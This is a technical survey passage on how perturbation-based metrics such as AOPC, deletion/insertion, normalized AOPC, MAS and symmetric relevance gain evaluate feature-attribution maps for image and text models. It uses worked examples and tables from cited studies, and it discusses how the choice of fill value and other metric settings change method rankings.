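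A short test doesn't always favour integrated gradients. Maess, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, stopped after 5% of the features and measured the area under the curve, where lower is better. On ImageNet, LRP and SmoothGrad both scored 4.81 and integrated gradients scored 5.03. On handwritten digits, Shapley values scored 3.49, LRP 3.53, integrated gradients 4.58 and SmoothGrad 5.10. LRP and SmoothGrad had an advantage, because Maess and colleagues report the best-scoring parameter setting for each of them but tried only one setting for integrated gradients.

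### Ranking once or after every removal

Samek and colleagues keep the ranking fixed rather than recomputing the map after each removal, although they call their procedure greedy and iterative. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) objects that pixel flipping treats features as if they could be decoupled. This is a problem when one feature can substitute for another.

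The model f = max(x₁, x₂) + 0.3x₃ at the input (1, 0.98, 1) shows the effect:

| Ranking | Order of removal | Scores | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, ranked once | x₁, x₃, x₂ | 1.3, 1.28, 0.98, 0 | 0.41 |
| Gradient, re-ranked after each removal | x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1.3, 1.28, 0.3, 0 | 0.58 |
| Occlusion, either way | x₃, x₁, x₂ | 1.3, 1, 0.98, 0 | 0.48 |
| Shapley values, ranked once | x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1.3, 1.28, 0.3, 0 | 0.58 |

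Once x₁ is gone, the score depends heavily on x₂, but the gradient's fixed ranking leaves x₂ until last. The gradient's result, 0.41, is below the random average of 0.49. Re-ranking raises it to 0.58, the highest possible value. Shapley values reach 0.58 without re-ranking because they account for combinations of features from the start. Occlusion measures only the effect of the next removal, so re-ranking doesn't help it.

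Re-ranking the pixels after each removal step is a fairer test of whether a method can find important features in any image it receives. It is unsuitable for judging a particular map, because a person looking at that map never sees the later ones. It also requires a new map at every step, which means 100 maps per image in the 2015 setup.

### Probability, logit or accuracy

Bach and colleagues plotted both the probability and the logit, which can give curves with very different shapes. Suppose there are two classes and the predicted class's logit exceeds the other by ten times the output of the original four-feature model. As the features are removed in the correct order, this gap falls from 10 to 5, 2, 0 and 0, and the probability falls from 99.995% to 99.3%, 88.1%, 50% and 50%. The first removal eliminates half of the original gap but lowers the probability by less than one percentage point,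 while the third eliminates only a fifth of the original gap and lowers the probability by 38 points.

An AOPC based on probabilities therefore gives most weight to removals that bring the model close to changing its prediction. It can also rise because the replacement pixels resemble another class. Using logits avoids both problems, but images with large logits then dominate the average. DFKI's catalogue lists further options, including relative changes, loss and accuracy. *H-Sets* (2026) plots accuracy while removing the five most important features at each step. Accuracy changes only when the top class does, so in the two-class example it would stay the same for the first two removals.

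### Signed or absolute values

If a method assigns signed values, the evaluator must decide whether to rank pixels that count strongly against the class first or last. Bach and colleagues ranked them last and tested them separately. They computed the map of a "3" for the wrong class "8" and flipped the most negative pixels, which contradicted an "8". Partway through, the network classified the threes as eights. The same test on fours with "9" as the target was less successful. The result looked like a noisy blob on a stick, and the prediction for "9" rose only moderately.

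*MambaLIFT* (2026), which explains a recent type of image model, instead sums each pixel's values over the colour channels and ranks pixels by the absolute value of that sum. This order suits a map meant to show which pixels have a large effect in either direction. But AOPC gives credit only for falls in the model's score for the class, so a map can get a lower AOPC for correctly identifying a pixel that counts against the class, as in the example with a weight of −0.6.

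### Choosing the settings to choose the winner

Wickstrøm and colleagues examined how far someone could manipulate a comparison of explanation methods by choosing among settings common in the literature. They varied the number of pixels removed per step, what replaced them and whether the maps were normalised, then searched for the combination that most favoured one method over the others. On a set of chest X-rays, they could make LRP, the gradient or KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values) rank first.

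They also report large improvements in the scores of individual methods, but these are less informative. Their score is an area under the curve. If, unlike AOPC, it isn't divided by the number of steps, removing twice as many pixels at a time roughly halves it. On handwritten digits, the scores range from about 7 to 51 across settings, and much of that variation is probably due to the number of steps, which ranged from 14 to 56. The changes in ranking are a more serious problem, because all the methods in a comparison had the same number of steps.

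Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every reasonable combination of settings and averaging the ranks. On their scale, where 0 is best, the averages across four datasets were 0.29 for LRP (standard deviation 0.14), 0.31 for KernelSHAP (0.31) and 0.41 for the gradient (0.30). LRP and KernelSHAP are too close to separate. Averaging makes it harder to pick a convenient setting, but someone still has to decide which settings are reasonable, and each added setting increases the number of runs.

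## Reverse order, insertion and normalised scores

A most-relevant-first curve mainly tests the top of a ranking. Removing the features in the opposite order, least relevant first (LeRF), tests the bottom. If the map is right about which features don't matter, the model should keep most of its score while they disappear. The area between the perturbation curves (ABPC) combines the two orders:

ABPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ (f(x_LeRF⁽ᵏ⁾) − f(x_MoRF⁽ᵏ⁾)), summed over k = 0 to L and averaged over images

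The two images in the formula are the results of k replacements in each order, and a larger area is better.

For the four-feature model from the AOPC example, f = 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.2x₃ + 0·x₄, the correct ranking gives scores of 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0 and 0 in MoRF order and 1, 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0 in LeRF order. The two sequences differ by 0.32 on average.

Random orders have the same average curve in both directions, so their expected ABPC is zero on every model, while their expected AOPC varies between models. A later measure, symmetric relevance gain, is also a difference between the two curves.

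The gradient can still score badly when a removal test uses both orders. Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Directed Prediction Change*, used a version of ABPC by Šimić, Sabol and Veas that gives early steps more weight. They tested it on linear models of credit records and skin images. The gradient scored barely better than random numbers, even though it describes a linear model's rates of change exactly, while integrated gradients scored far higher. The investment example shows the same mismatch.

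### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced two related scores that are now common for photographs. RISE itself is an attribution method. It hides random parts of an image several thousand times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave the class's probability high. The two scores work with any map:

- **Deletion** sets the highest-ranked pixels to zero, a fixed number at a time, until the image is black. The score is the area under the curve of the class's probability against the share of pixels removed. Lower is better.
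- **Insertion** starts with a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, highest-ranked first. The score is again the area under the curve, but higher is better.

In the four-feature example, deletion produces the scores 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0 and 0. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.30. If insertion starts from zeros instead of a blur, its scores are 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1 and 1, and the area is 0.70.

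The insertion scores are the LeRF scores in reverse order. Adding x₁ and x₂ by insertion gives the same input as removing x₄ and x₃ by LeRF. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) limits its experiments to MoRF and LeRF because researchers can convert them into deletion and insertion. With a single fixed replacement, insertion minus deletion equals the area between the MoRF and LeRF curves. That area is 0.40 here, and ABPC is 0.32 only because it averages the gap over five points, including the two endpoints, where the gap is zero.

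Petsiuk and colleagues break this link by using different fills for the two tests. On a plain canvas, the outline of the inserted pixels can look like an object. For example, an oval patch may pass for a balloon. Blur has no sharp edges, so they chose it for insertion. They didn't use it for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

Suppose blurring halves every feature in the example. Insertion then starts at 0.5, and the correct order scores 0.85 instead of 0.70. The reversed order's score rises more, from 0.30 to 0.65, so the gap between the best and worst maps shrinks by half. Petsiuk and colleagues likewise report that starting from a blur gave every method a higher insertion score.

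They compared four methods on ImageNet's validation photographs:

| Method | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Insertion, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Sliding-window occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

RISE came first in every column. Its lead in insertion was clear, but its lead in deletion on VGG-16 was only 0.003, about the same as the standard deviation between its runs (0.0025). The comparison doesn't include a random order, so it is hard to tell how much of each score any reasonable map would have achieved. RISE builds its maps by darkening parts of the image and recording the class's probability, which is close to what deletion measures. This similarity may have helped RISE, but it can't fully explain the lead, because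 sliding-window occlusion also hides parts of the image and came last.

### Whether the top features are needed or sufficient

Deletion tests whether the top features are necessary for the model's output, and insertion tests whether they are sufficient. The two tests always agree in a linear model, because removing some features lowers the score by the same amount that those features produce alone. Deletion and insertion therefore add up to 1 for every order in the four-feature example.

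When features interact, the tests can come apart. For two features that both equal 1, with zero as the replacement:

| Model | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| max(x₁, x₂) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| x₁·x₂ | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the model outputs the maximum of the two features, either one is sufficient and neither is necessary, so a map scores well on insertion and poorly on deletion. If it outputs their product, both are necessary, so the scores are reversed. No map could score better or worse, because the features are interchangeable.

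*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues that deletion is the better test because its early steps stay close to the real image, while insertion starts far away from it. The paper also reports that sharp maps tend to do well on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion, where they add useful secondary information to an almost empty image. This would fit RISE's larger lead in insertion. However, the preference for deletion favours the paper's own attribution method, which does best on that test. MoRF and LeRF can rank methods in opposite orders, which *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) attributes to information that features share.

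For text classifiers, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned the same two questions into scores called comprehensiveness and sufficiency. If r is the set of words that an explanation selects, and f is the probability of the predicted class:

comprehensiveness = f(whole text) − f(text without r)

sufficiency = f(whole text) − f(r alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite its name, low sufficiency. To score a full ranking, DeYoung and colleagues average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens (words or parts of words). The table shows three of their seven datasets, which cover film reviews, fact-checking (FEVER) and whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI). "Attention" ranks tokens by the weights the model's attention layer gives them.

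| Ranking | Reviews, compr. | Reviews, suff. | FEVER, compr. | FEVER, suff. | e-SNLI, compr. | e-SNLI, suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

LIME did best throughout. On FEVER, removing the gradient's top tokens hurt the prediction more than removing random ones, but keeping only those tokens preserved the prediction slightly less well than keeping random ones. Of the three methods, attention best matched the words that people had marked as evidence in the reviews but had the lowest comprehensiveness, so here too plausibility did not imply faithfulness.

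Sufficiency can also be negative. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, LIME scored −0.079, which means the model was more confident with only the selected tokens than with the whole text.

### Comparing different models

Insertion scores were better on ResNet-50 than on VGG-16, but all four methods had worse deletion scores on ResNet-50. Petsiuk and colleagues write that the scores are better for ResNet-50 and that this makes sense because it is the better classifier, which doesn't fit the deletion results. One possible reason for both results is that ResNet-50 stays more confident when part of an image is missing. That would raise the curves in both tests, whatever the quality of the maps.

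The two-feature models show how much the AOPC can depend on the model alone. For max(x₁, x₂), the first removal has no effect and the second lowers the score by 1, so the AOPC is (0 + 0 + 1)/3, or 1/3. For x₁·x₂, the first removal lowers the score to 0, so the AOPC is 2/3. Someone comparing these numbers might conclude that the second model has more faithful explanations, although within each model every possible map gets the same AOPC.

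*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier proposal to normalise AOPC so that it depends less on the model's original confidence. Correcting for confidence wouldn't help here, because both models start with a score of 1.

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) gives four more examples. Each model takes four features that all equal 1 and returns a score of 1. Edin and colleagues leave the unchanged input out of the average, so their numbers are slightly higher than the usual formula gives. In the table, OR needs at least one of its two features and AND needs both.

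| Model | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄ | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄ | 0.350 | 0.900 |
| 0.7(x₁ OR x₂) + 0.3(x₃ OR x₄) | 0.325 | 0.600 |
| 0.7(x₁ AND x₂) + 0.3(x₃ AND x₄) | 0.650 | 0.925 |

The worst ranking for the AND model scores higher than the best ranking for the OR model. Scores also differ between the two linear models, because the second relies mostly on one feature. ABPC doesn't fix this, since a perfect map would get 0.20 on the first linear model and 0.44 on the second.

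Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that compared AOPC across models, for example to argue that a new training method makes a model easier to explain. Such a result could just mean that the new model relies on fewer words.

### Normalized AOPC

Their remedy is to place each score between the lowest and highest values that any order could achieve for the same model and input:

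NAOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The worst possible order scores 0 and the best scores 1. (The equation printed in the paper subtracts the highest value in the numerator, which would give scores from −1 to 0, but the accompanying algorithm is correct.) In the original four-feature example, the lowest and highest possible AOPC are 0.34 and 0.66, so a map that swaps x₁ and x₂ has an AOPC of 0.62 and an NAOPC of 0.875.

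The difficult part is finding the limits. Trying every order is feasible only for short inputs, since 12 features already have about 479 million orders. The number of model runs could be much smaller than that, because the score at each step depends only on which features are missing, and 12 features have just 4,096 subsets. But that number doubles with each additional feature. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search:

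1. Try each feature as the first one to remove.
2. Keep the B partial orders with the largest total drop in score so far.
3. Extend each of these by every remaining feature, and again keep the best B.
4. Continue until no features are left, then repeat the search for the smallest total drop.

A narrow beam can miss features that matter only in combination. For max(x₁, x₂) + 0.3x₃ at (1, 0.98, 1), a beam of one starts with x₃, which has the largest immediate effect, and finds an upper limit of 0.48. The true limit is 0.58, because removing both x₁ and x₂ first lowers the output more, and a beam of two finds this order. Shapley values also reach 0.58, so with limits of 0.40 and 0.48 their normalised score would be 2.25, above the intended maximum of 1.

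Edin and colleagues tested twelve language models and eight attribution methods on five text datasets. Using an exhaustive search on short Yelp reviews, they found that the average upper limit of AOPC was about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. An AOPC of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first model and poor for the second.

They then measured how much normalisation changed the rankings, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. They compute "sufficiency" by removing all the words in LeRF order, whereas DeYoung and colleagues look only at what happens when the top words remain.

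| Dataset | Ranking of models, compr. | Ranking of models, suff. | Ranking of methods, compr. | Ranking of methods, suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalisation usually changed the ranking of models more than the ranking of methods. Edin and colleagues call this pattern consistent across all the datasets, but sufficiency on SNLI is an exception. For a single input, normalisation subtracts and divides by the same numbers for every method, so it can't change their order. It can change their order only in an average over many inputs, because each input has its own limits.

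A beam of five took about a minute on an A100 data-centre graphics processor for a text with 100 features, and about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens. Researchers can reuse the limits for every attribution method, but they need new ones for each model. A beam of five was enough for most datasets, but AG-News needed a beam of 1,000, or about 200 times as many model runs, even though its texts are short. Edin and colleagues suspect that the AG-News models respond to combinations of words, as in the three-feature example.

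Normalised scores can also exaggerate trivial differences. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 0.98), the two possible orders have AOPCs of 0.340 and 0.333, which normalise to 1 and 0. At (1, 1) the limits are equal and the formula divides by zero. An average of normalised scores is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how far apart the limits were.

### Taking the size of the numbers into account

Normalized AOPC still depends only on the ranking of the features. Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* that adding a constant to every pixel's attribution value leaves insertion and deletion scores unchanged, even though the map then gives credit to pixels that had none. They propose Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), which compares two curves at each step of the insertion test. The first is the model's score, rescaled to run from 0 to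 1, and the second is the share of the map's total magnitude that belongs to the pixels inserted so far. MAS subtracts the gap between them from the insertion curve as a penalty. In the deletion test, where lower is better, it adds the penalty instead.

These four maps for the original four-feature model all rank the features correctly:

| Map | Ordinary insertion | Penalty | MAS insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
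| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0) | 0.700 | 0 | 0.700 |
| (4, 3, 2, 1) | 0.700 | 0.075 | 0.625 |
| (0.75, 0.55, 0.45, 0.25) | 0.700 | 0.100 | 0.600 |
| (100, 2, 1, 0) | 0.700 | 0.165 | 0.535 |

The first map gives the true contributions and has no penalty. The third is the same map with 0.25 added to every number.

On a photograph of a warplane, Walker and colleagues compared a variant of integrated gradients with guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it passes the gradient backwards. The integrated gradients variant scored slightly higher on ordinary insertion, 0.992 to 0.975. But its map was noisier and had a penalty of 0.183, compared with the other method's 0.067, so guided backpropagation scored higher on MAS, 0.908 to 0.809.

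MAS also ranked methods more consistently from image to image. For three methods on ImageNet photographs, agreement between images (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect) was 0.63 for MAS insertion and 0.48 for ordinary insertion. Consistency is weak evidence that the rankings are right, because a metric that always gave the best score to the map with the fewest bright pixels would also be consistent.

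The penalty makes sense when feature contributions add together, but it can mislead when features overlap. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1), inserting the first feature raises the model's output to 1. A map of (1, 0) matches this response exactly and gets a MAS insertion score of 0.75. The even split (0.5, 0.5) gets only 0.50, although the two features play identical roles.

### Models that generate text

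A model that describes a photograph produces a sequence of tokens rather than a single class score, so researchers need a different number to plot. Two papers from 2026 use the probability that the model assigns to a fixed answer as pixels are removed.

Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, score the answer that the model gave for the intact image. They average the log-probabilities of its tokens and rescale this average so that the original image scores 100 and a blank image scores 0. They then remove or insert 5%, 15% and 30% of the pixels. On captions for COCO photographs, their method had the best deletion scores at all three levels (71, 59 and 50). No method clearly won on insertion, and at 30% theirs and two others all scored between 45 and 46.

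On another dataset, OpenPSG, all seven methods had negative insertion scores, between −2.7 and −11.8, with 5% of the pixels inserted. Inserting the pixels ranked most important thus made the model's answer less likely than it was for a blank image. The model may be reacting to how unusual isolated pixels on a blank image are as an input.

This rescaling sets the two ends of the curve but does not standardise the range of scores that different orders could achieve. The models max(x₁, x₂) and x₁·x₂ already start at 1 and end at 0, so they would keep their AOPCs of 1/3 and 2/3.

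*DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) instead uses perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, and divides the perplexity for the damaged image by that for the original. If the damage lowers the probability of each token in the answer from 0.5 to 0.1, the perplexity rises from 2 to 10 and the ratio is 5. (The formula in the main text has an extra exponential, which would turn the 5 into about 2,981, but the appendix gives the plain ratio.) Since perplexity rises as the model becomes less certain, a large area under the curve is now good for deletion and a small one is good for insertion.

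They chose perplexity over metrics that compare newly generated text with a reference. A model shown a damaged picture of a coucal, a kind of cuckoo, may call it "a bird". Word-matching metrics penalise this answer heavily, while meaning-based metrics score it too highly.

Their results show why it helps to remove pixels in both orders. On ImageNet photographs with the model BakLLaVA, integrated gradients had the second-highest area of nine methods when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first, 13.5 compared with 18.1 for DEX-AR. But when the lowest-ranked pixels were removed first, its area was still 12.8, compared with 2.5 for DEX-AR. Its ranking therefore carried little information about which pixels mattered, and a MoRF curve alone would not have shown this.

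The curves cover the removal of 0% to 90% of the pixels, so an area of 0.9 means that perplexity didn't change on average. For LLaVA-1.5 on questions about photographs, every method had an area between 0.88 and 0.93 when the most relevant pixels were removed first. Removing those pixels hardly affected how well the model predicted the answer, so it is hard to tell the methods apart. For the Florence-2 model on ImageNet, all the areas were below 0.9, so removing pixels in either order made the expected answer slightly more likely.

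Bousselham and colleagues measure the perplexity of the correct answer, but their maps explain the words the model generated. If the model answers wrongly, the map and the curve refer to different texts. Gong and colleagues avoid this by scoring the model's own answer. Both averages, however, include words such as "the" and "is", which the model can often predict without the image.

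## What replaces a removed pixel

An ordinary image classifier needs a number at every position, so researchers remove a pixel by overwriting it with another number, called the replacement value or fill. The choice of fill can determine which feature looks more important, even in a model with only two features.

The model f = 3x₁ + x₂ scores 2.5 at the input (0.5, 1). Replacing xᵢ with rᵢ lowers the score by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), where wᵢ is the weight of feature i.

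| Fill | Fall in score, x₁ | Fall in score, x₂ | Best feature to remove first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.5 | 1.0 | x₁ |
| Mean of the data, here (0.4, 0) | 0.3 | 1.0 | x₂ |
| Random number from 0 to 1 (average fall) | 0 | 0.5 | x₂ |

A map that ranks x₁ first gets the better deletion score with zero fill and the worse one with mean fill. Neither result is a mistake, because zero fill compares the input with an empty one and mean fill compares it with a typical one. x₁ contributes a lot to the score, but its value is close to typical, so it explains little of why this input scores higher than most.

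A feature that already equals the fill can't affect the curve at all, as Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2021) prove in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*. With black fill, for example, a map gets no credit for highlighting the black fur of a dog. They also measured deletion on handwritten digits, which are white on black, with fills ranging from black to white. Lower is better:

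| Method | Black fill | Mid-grey fill | White fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 66 | 271 | 648 |
| Occlusion | 120 | 425 | 957 |
| Gradient | 215 | 210 | 364 |
| Counterfactual | 841 | 91 | 101 |
| Random order | 453 | 393 | 496 |

The counterfactual method looks for a few pixels whose change would alter the prediction. It scored worst with black fill and best with white, while SHAP scored best with black and worse than random with white. Black fill can only erase ink and white fill can only add it, so different pixels matter in each test. SHAP and occlusion also had an advantage in the black-fill test because they used black to represent absent pixels when computing their maps.

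### Rankings of methods on photographs

The most extensive comparison of fills is *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024), which scored more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 classifier using 11 fills. Some fills were noise and some were a single colour, such as black or the dataset's average colour. Others shuffled or averaged the image's own pixels, or scrambled its spatial frequencies.

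Under deletion, the ranking of the methods depended heavily on the fill. A vision transformer, tested with nine fills, gave equally unstable deletion rankings.

Insertion rankings were much steadier than deletion rankings on ResNet-50, but only slightly steadier on the transformer. Even for ResNet-50, Picard and colleagues don't consider insertion more trustworthy. At each step they measured how far the image's internal representation was from that of the nearest training image. They then marked the steps that make up 80% of the area under each curve. For deletion, these steps mostly involved images close to the training data. For insertion, they mostly involved images far from it. (The 80% is a cut-off applied to both tests, so the finding is where those steps fall, not the percentage itself.)

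The difference makes sense, since insertion starts from an image made entirely of fill. Picard and colleagues suggest that, whatever the fill, insertion favours the method that needs the fewest steps to turn this image into one like those the model was trained on. This would explain the steady rankings, but the researchers infer it from the curves and don't test it separately.

### The best method for a linear model

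Picard and colleagues also try to show that the problem exists in linear models. When removed features are set to zero, the deletion score is lowest if features are removed in decreasing order of their contribution, wᵢxᵢ. Gradient times input, integrated gradients with a zero baseline, occlusion and RISE all produce this order. RISE scores each feature as half its contribution plus a constant, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

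The second proposition covers the case where the evaluator adds noise between 0 and 1 to a feature instead of overwriting it. It states that the gradient and SmoothGrad now give the best order, with the largest weight first. This is backwards, because the noise averages 0.5 and so raises the score by wᵢ/2 on average, which means that starting with the largest weight raises the score fastest. In the two-feature example, the gradient's order takes the score from 2.5 to 4.0 and then 4.5, while the opposite order takes it from 2.5 to 3.0 and then 4.5, a lower and therefore better deletion curve.

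The error comes from a sign. The proof for zero fill omits a minus sign but still reaches the right conclusion. The proof for noise reaches the same conclusion, which is wrong there because the sign is positive.

The fill can still determine whether deletion favours a map of contributions or a map of rates, because subtracting the noise instead of adding it would make the gradient's order the best one. However, the proposition doesn't explain the results on photographs, since the noise fills in those experiments overwrite pixels. When uniform noise overwrites the features of a linear model, integrated gradients with a mid-grey reference image, not the plain gradient, gives the best order.

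### Removing information without creating strange images

Picard and colleagues want a fill to remove the information in a region while keeping the image similar to the model's training data. They measure removal by how far the model's logits fall, and similarity by the distance to the nearest training image. None of the existing fills did well on both measures, and those that removed more information also moved images further from the training data.

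A fill that looks empty to a person may still influence a network's prediction. ResNet-50 confidently predicted a class for most of the fill-only images that Picard and colleagues gave it. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* likewise concludes that nobody has shown any fill to be uninformative.

The pattern of removed pixels can also lower the score. In that study, removing random pixels from photographs initially lowered VGG-16's score faster than removing the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest, with both zero and noise fills. Grad-CAM's top pixels form a solid block, while random pixels leave scattered holes. To separate the effects of location and scatter, the researchers removed random pixels from within Grad-CAM's top region. This lowered the score faster than either of the other orders, so both factors contributed. A speckled map can therefore score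 better than a smooth one partly because removing scattered pixels makes the image more unusual.

Inpainting is meant to avoid strange images by filling the gap with plausible content based on the surroundings. Picard and colleagues object that it can put the evidence back. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them and a good map highlights that snow, an inpainting model will replace it with more snow, and the classifier's score won't fall. They also show two very different masks, one scattered and one structured, that lead to nearly the same reconstruction and therefore similar deletion scores.

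The objection is weaker when the generator can't produce the evidence in question. *IBO* (Afshar, Hashembeiki and colleagues, 2024) uses a diffusion model (one that generates images by gradually removing noise) trained only on healthy tissue. The researchers used it to overwrite the regions that a map highlighted in microscope images of lymph nodes, starting with the brightest, and checked whether the classifier still predicted a tumour. They report that this fill predicted how well explanation methods perform with 71% precision, compared with 42% for traditional fills. The test also has a clear meaning, because it measures whether the classifier would still predict a tumour if the highlighted tissue were healthy. But a classifier with 1,000 classes has no obvious equivalent of healthy tissue.

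Picard and colleagues instead propose a separate fill for each model. They start with the average strength of each spatial frequency in the dataset, then adjust the phase of each one to bring the activity in the model's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible. If it reaches zero, the logits depend only on the last layer's biases. The resulting image looks very different across models.

This fill achieved a better trade-off than the existing ones, partly because both criteria depend on the activity that the procedure minimises. With zero activity, there is almost nothing to raise the logits, and the distance to the training data can be no greater than the length of the smallest training representation. The procedure also makes a whole image neutral, but a patch of that image may not be neutral inside a photograph. A good trade-off also doesn't show that the resulting rankings of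 methods are more accurate.

### Symmetric relevance gain

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, looked for a score that depends less on the fill rather than a better fill. They built 40 versions of the removal test by combining five fills, four region sizes and two ResNet-50 models. The fills were the average colour, a colour from the same image, patches of another training image, a simple inpainting algorithm and a diffusion model.

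Six attribution methods and a random order were ranked on 100 photographs using 40 versions of the test. These versions produced 17 different rankings when the most relevant regions were removed first (MoRF) and 23 when the least relevant were removed first (LeRF). With a fixed fill, LeRF is equivalent to insertion, so these results don't support the idea that insertion is generally the steadier test.

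To compare the versions, Blücher and colleagues remove regions in random order and record the model's average probability for the original class. They call this average the R-OMS score, short for "reference out-of-model-scope", and treat a high score as a sign that the model's outputs on the altered images are reliable. The choice of fill affected the score most, with a typical spread of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of regions and 0.055 for the model.

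Diffusion inpainting had the highest R-OMS scores throughout. Patches from other photographs scored low, even though each patch was natural, because they gave the model contradictory evidence. Average-colour fill scored low on a standard ResNet-50 but high on a ResNet-50 trained with a more elaborate procedure, which had apparently made it insensitive to blank patches.

Blücher and colleagues treat a high score as a sign of reliability, but Picard and colleagues could treat it as a failure to remove information. A fill that left the image unchanged would get the highest score of all, and inpainting that restores the snow behind a husky also raises the score.

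The R-OMS score also limits how far a map can beat random order. Let R be the area under the random curve, and suppose the original probability is 1. Because every curve stays between 0 and 1, a MoRF curve can beat random order by at most R, and a LeRF curve by at most 1 − R. If a fill destroys the prediction quickly and R is 0.2, these limits are 0.2 and 0.8, so MoRF has much less room than LeRF to separate good maps from bad ones.

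Symmetric relevance gain (SRG) adds the two improvements over random order:

SRG = (LeRF area − R) + (R − MoRF area) = LeRF area − MoRF area

R cancels out, and the theoretical maximum is 1 for every fill. SRG measures the same gap between curves as ABPC, but the derivation gives a reason to expect it to be more stable. Across the 40 versions, SRG produced seven rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's SRG score was 0.0005, while the variance of its improvement over random order was 0.011 under MoRF and 0.013 under LeRF.

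In a further comparison, using simple inpainting and 25 regions per image, Shapley values reached an SRG of 0.47, LRP 0.35, the gradient 0.25 and integrated gradients 0.23. Shapley values had an advantage because they used the same inpainting to represent absent regions. When they used average colour instead, their score fell to 0.40, which was still the highest.

Picard and colleagues tested SRG with 12 methods and 10 fills, and found that the ranking still depended on the fill. They attribute the difference to Blücher and colleagues not including any fills that remove a lot of information. This explanation is not entirely convincing, since patches from other photographs destroyed the prediction quickly. The number of methods may also matter, because 12 methods form 66 pairs that could swap places, while six methods and a random order form only 21.

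The linear example shows why SRG can't completely remove the dependence on the fill. For a map that ranks x₁ first, the average gap between the LeRF and MoRF curves is 0.17 with zero fill and −0.23 with mean fill. SRG cancels the fill's overall effect on the score, but not its effect on which feature matters more. In a linear model, LeRF and MoRF always rank the methods the same way, so combining them doesn't change the ranking.

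### Dropping tokens from a vision transformer

Some models can omit part of an image. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so a researcher can delete the unwanted patches' tokens and run the model on the rest.

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) compared this approach with blacking out patches for a ResNet-50. As black patches spread over photographs, the ResNet increasingly predicted classes such as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "maze", which fit the pattern of squares better than they fit the rest of the picture. By the time a quarter of the image was black, its predictions were largely unrelated to the original class, even when the least salient patches were removed first.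 The transformer usually kept its original prediction or chose a related class.

Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias, and it can make a removal test useless. They removed the patches that four kinds of map ranked highest and counted how often the prediction changed:

- LIME maps of the model itself
- LIME maps of a second model with the same design but a different random start
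- LIME maps of the other architecture
- random maps

On ResNet-50, all four sets of maps changed the predictions at about the same rate. On the transformer, the maps ranked as one would expect if the test worked. Its own maps changed the predictions fastest, followed by its twin's, while the ResNet-50 and random maps had little effect.

Token dropping only partly explains why the transformer had less missingness bias than ResNet-50. The transformer also had much less bias when both models received black patches, although dropping tokens reduced it further. Experiments by Blücher and colleagues with a better-trained ResNet-50 suggest that training can make a similar difference. Jain and colleagues also found that retraining ResNet-50 on images with missing patches made the four kinds of map distinguishable.

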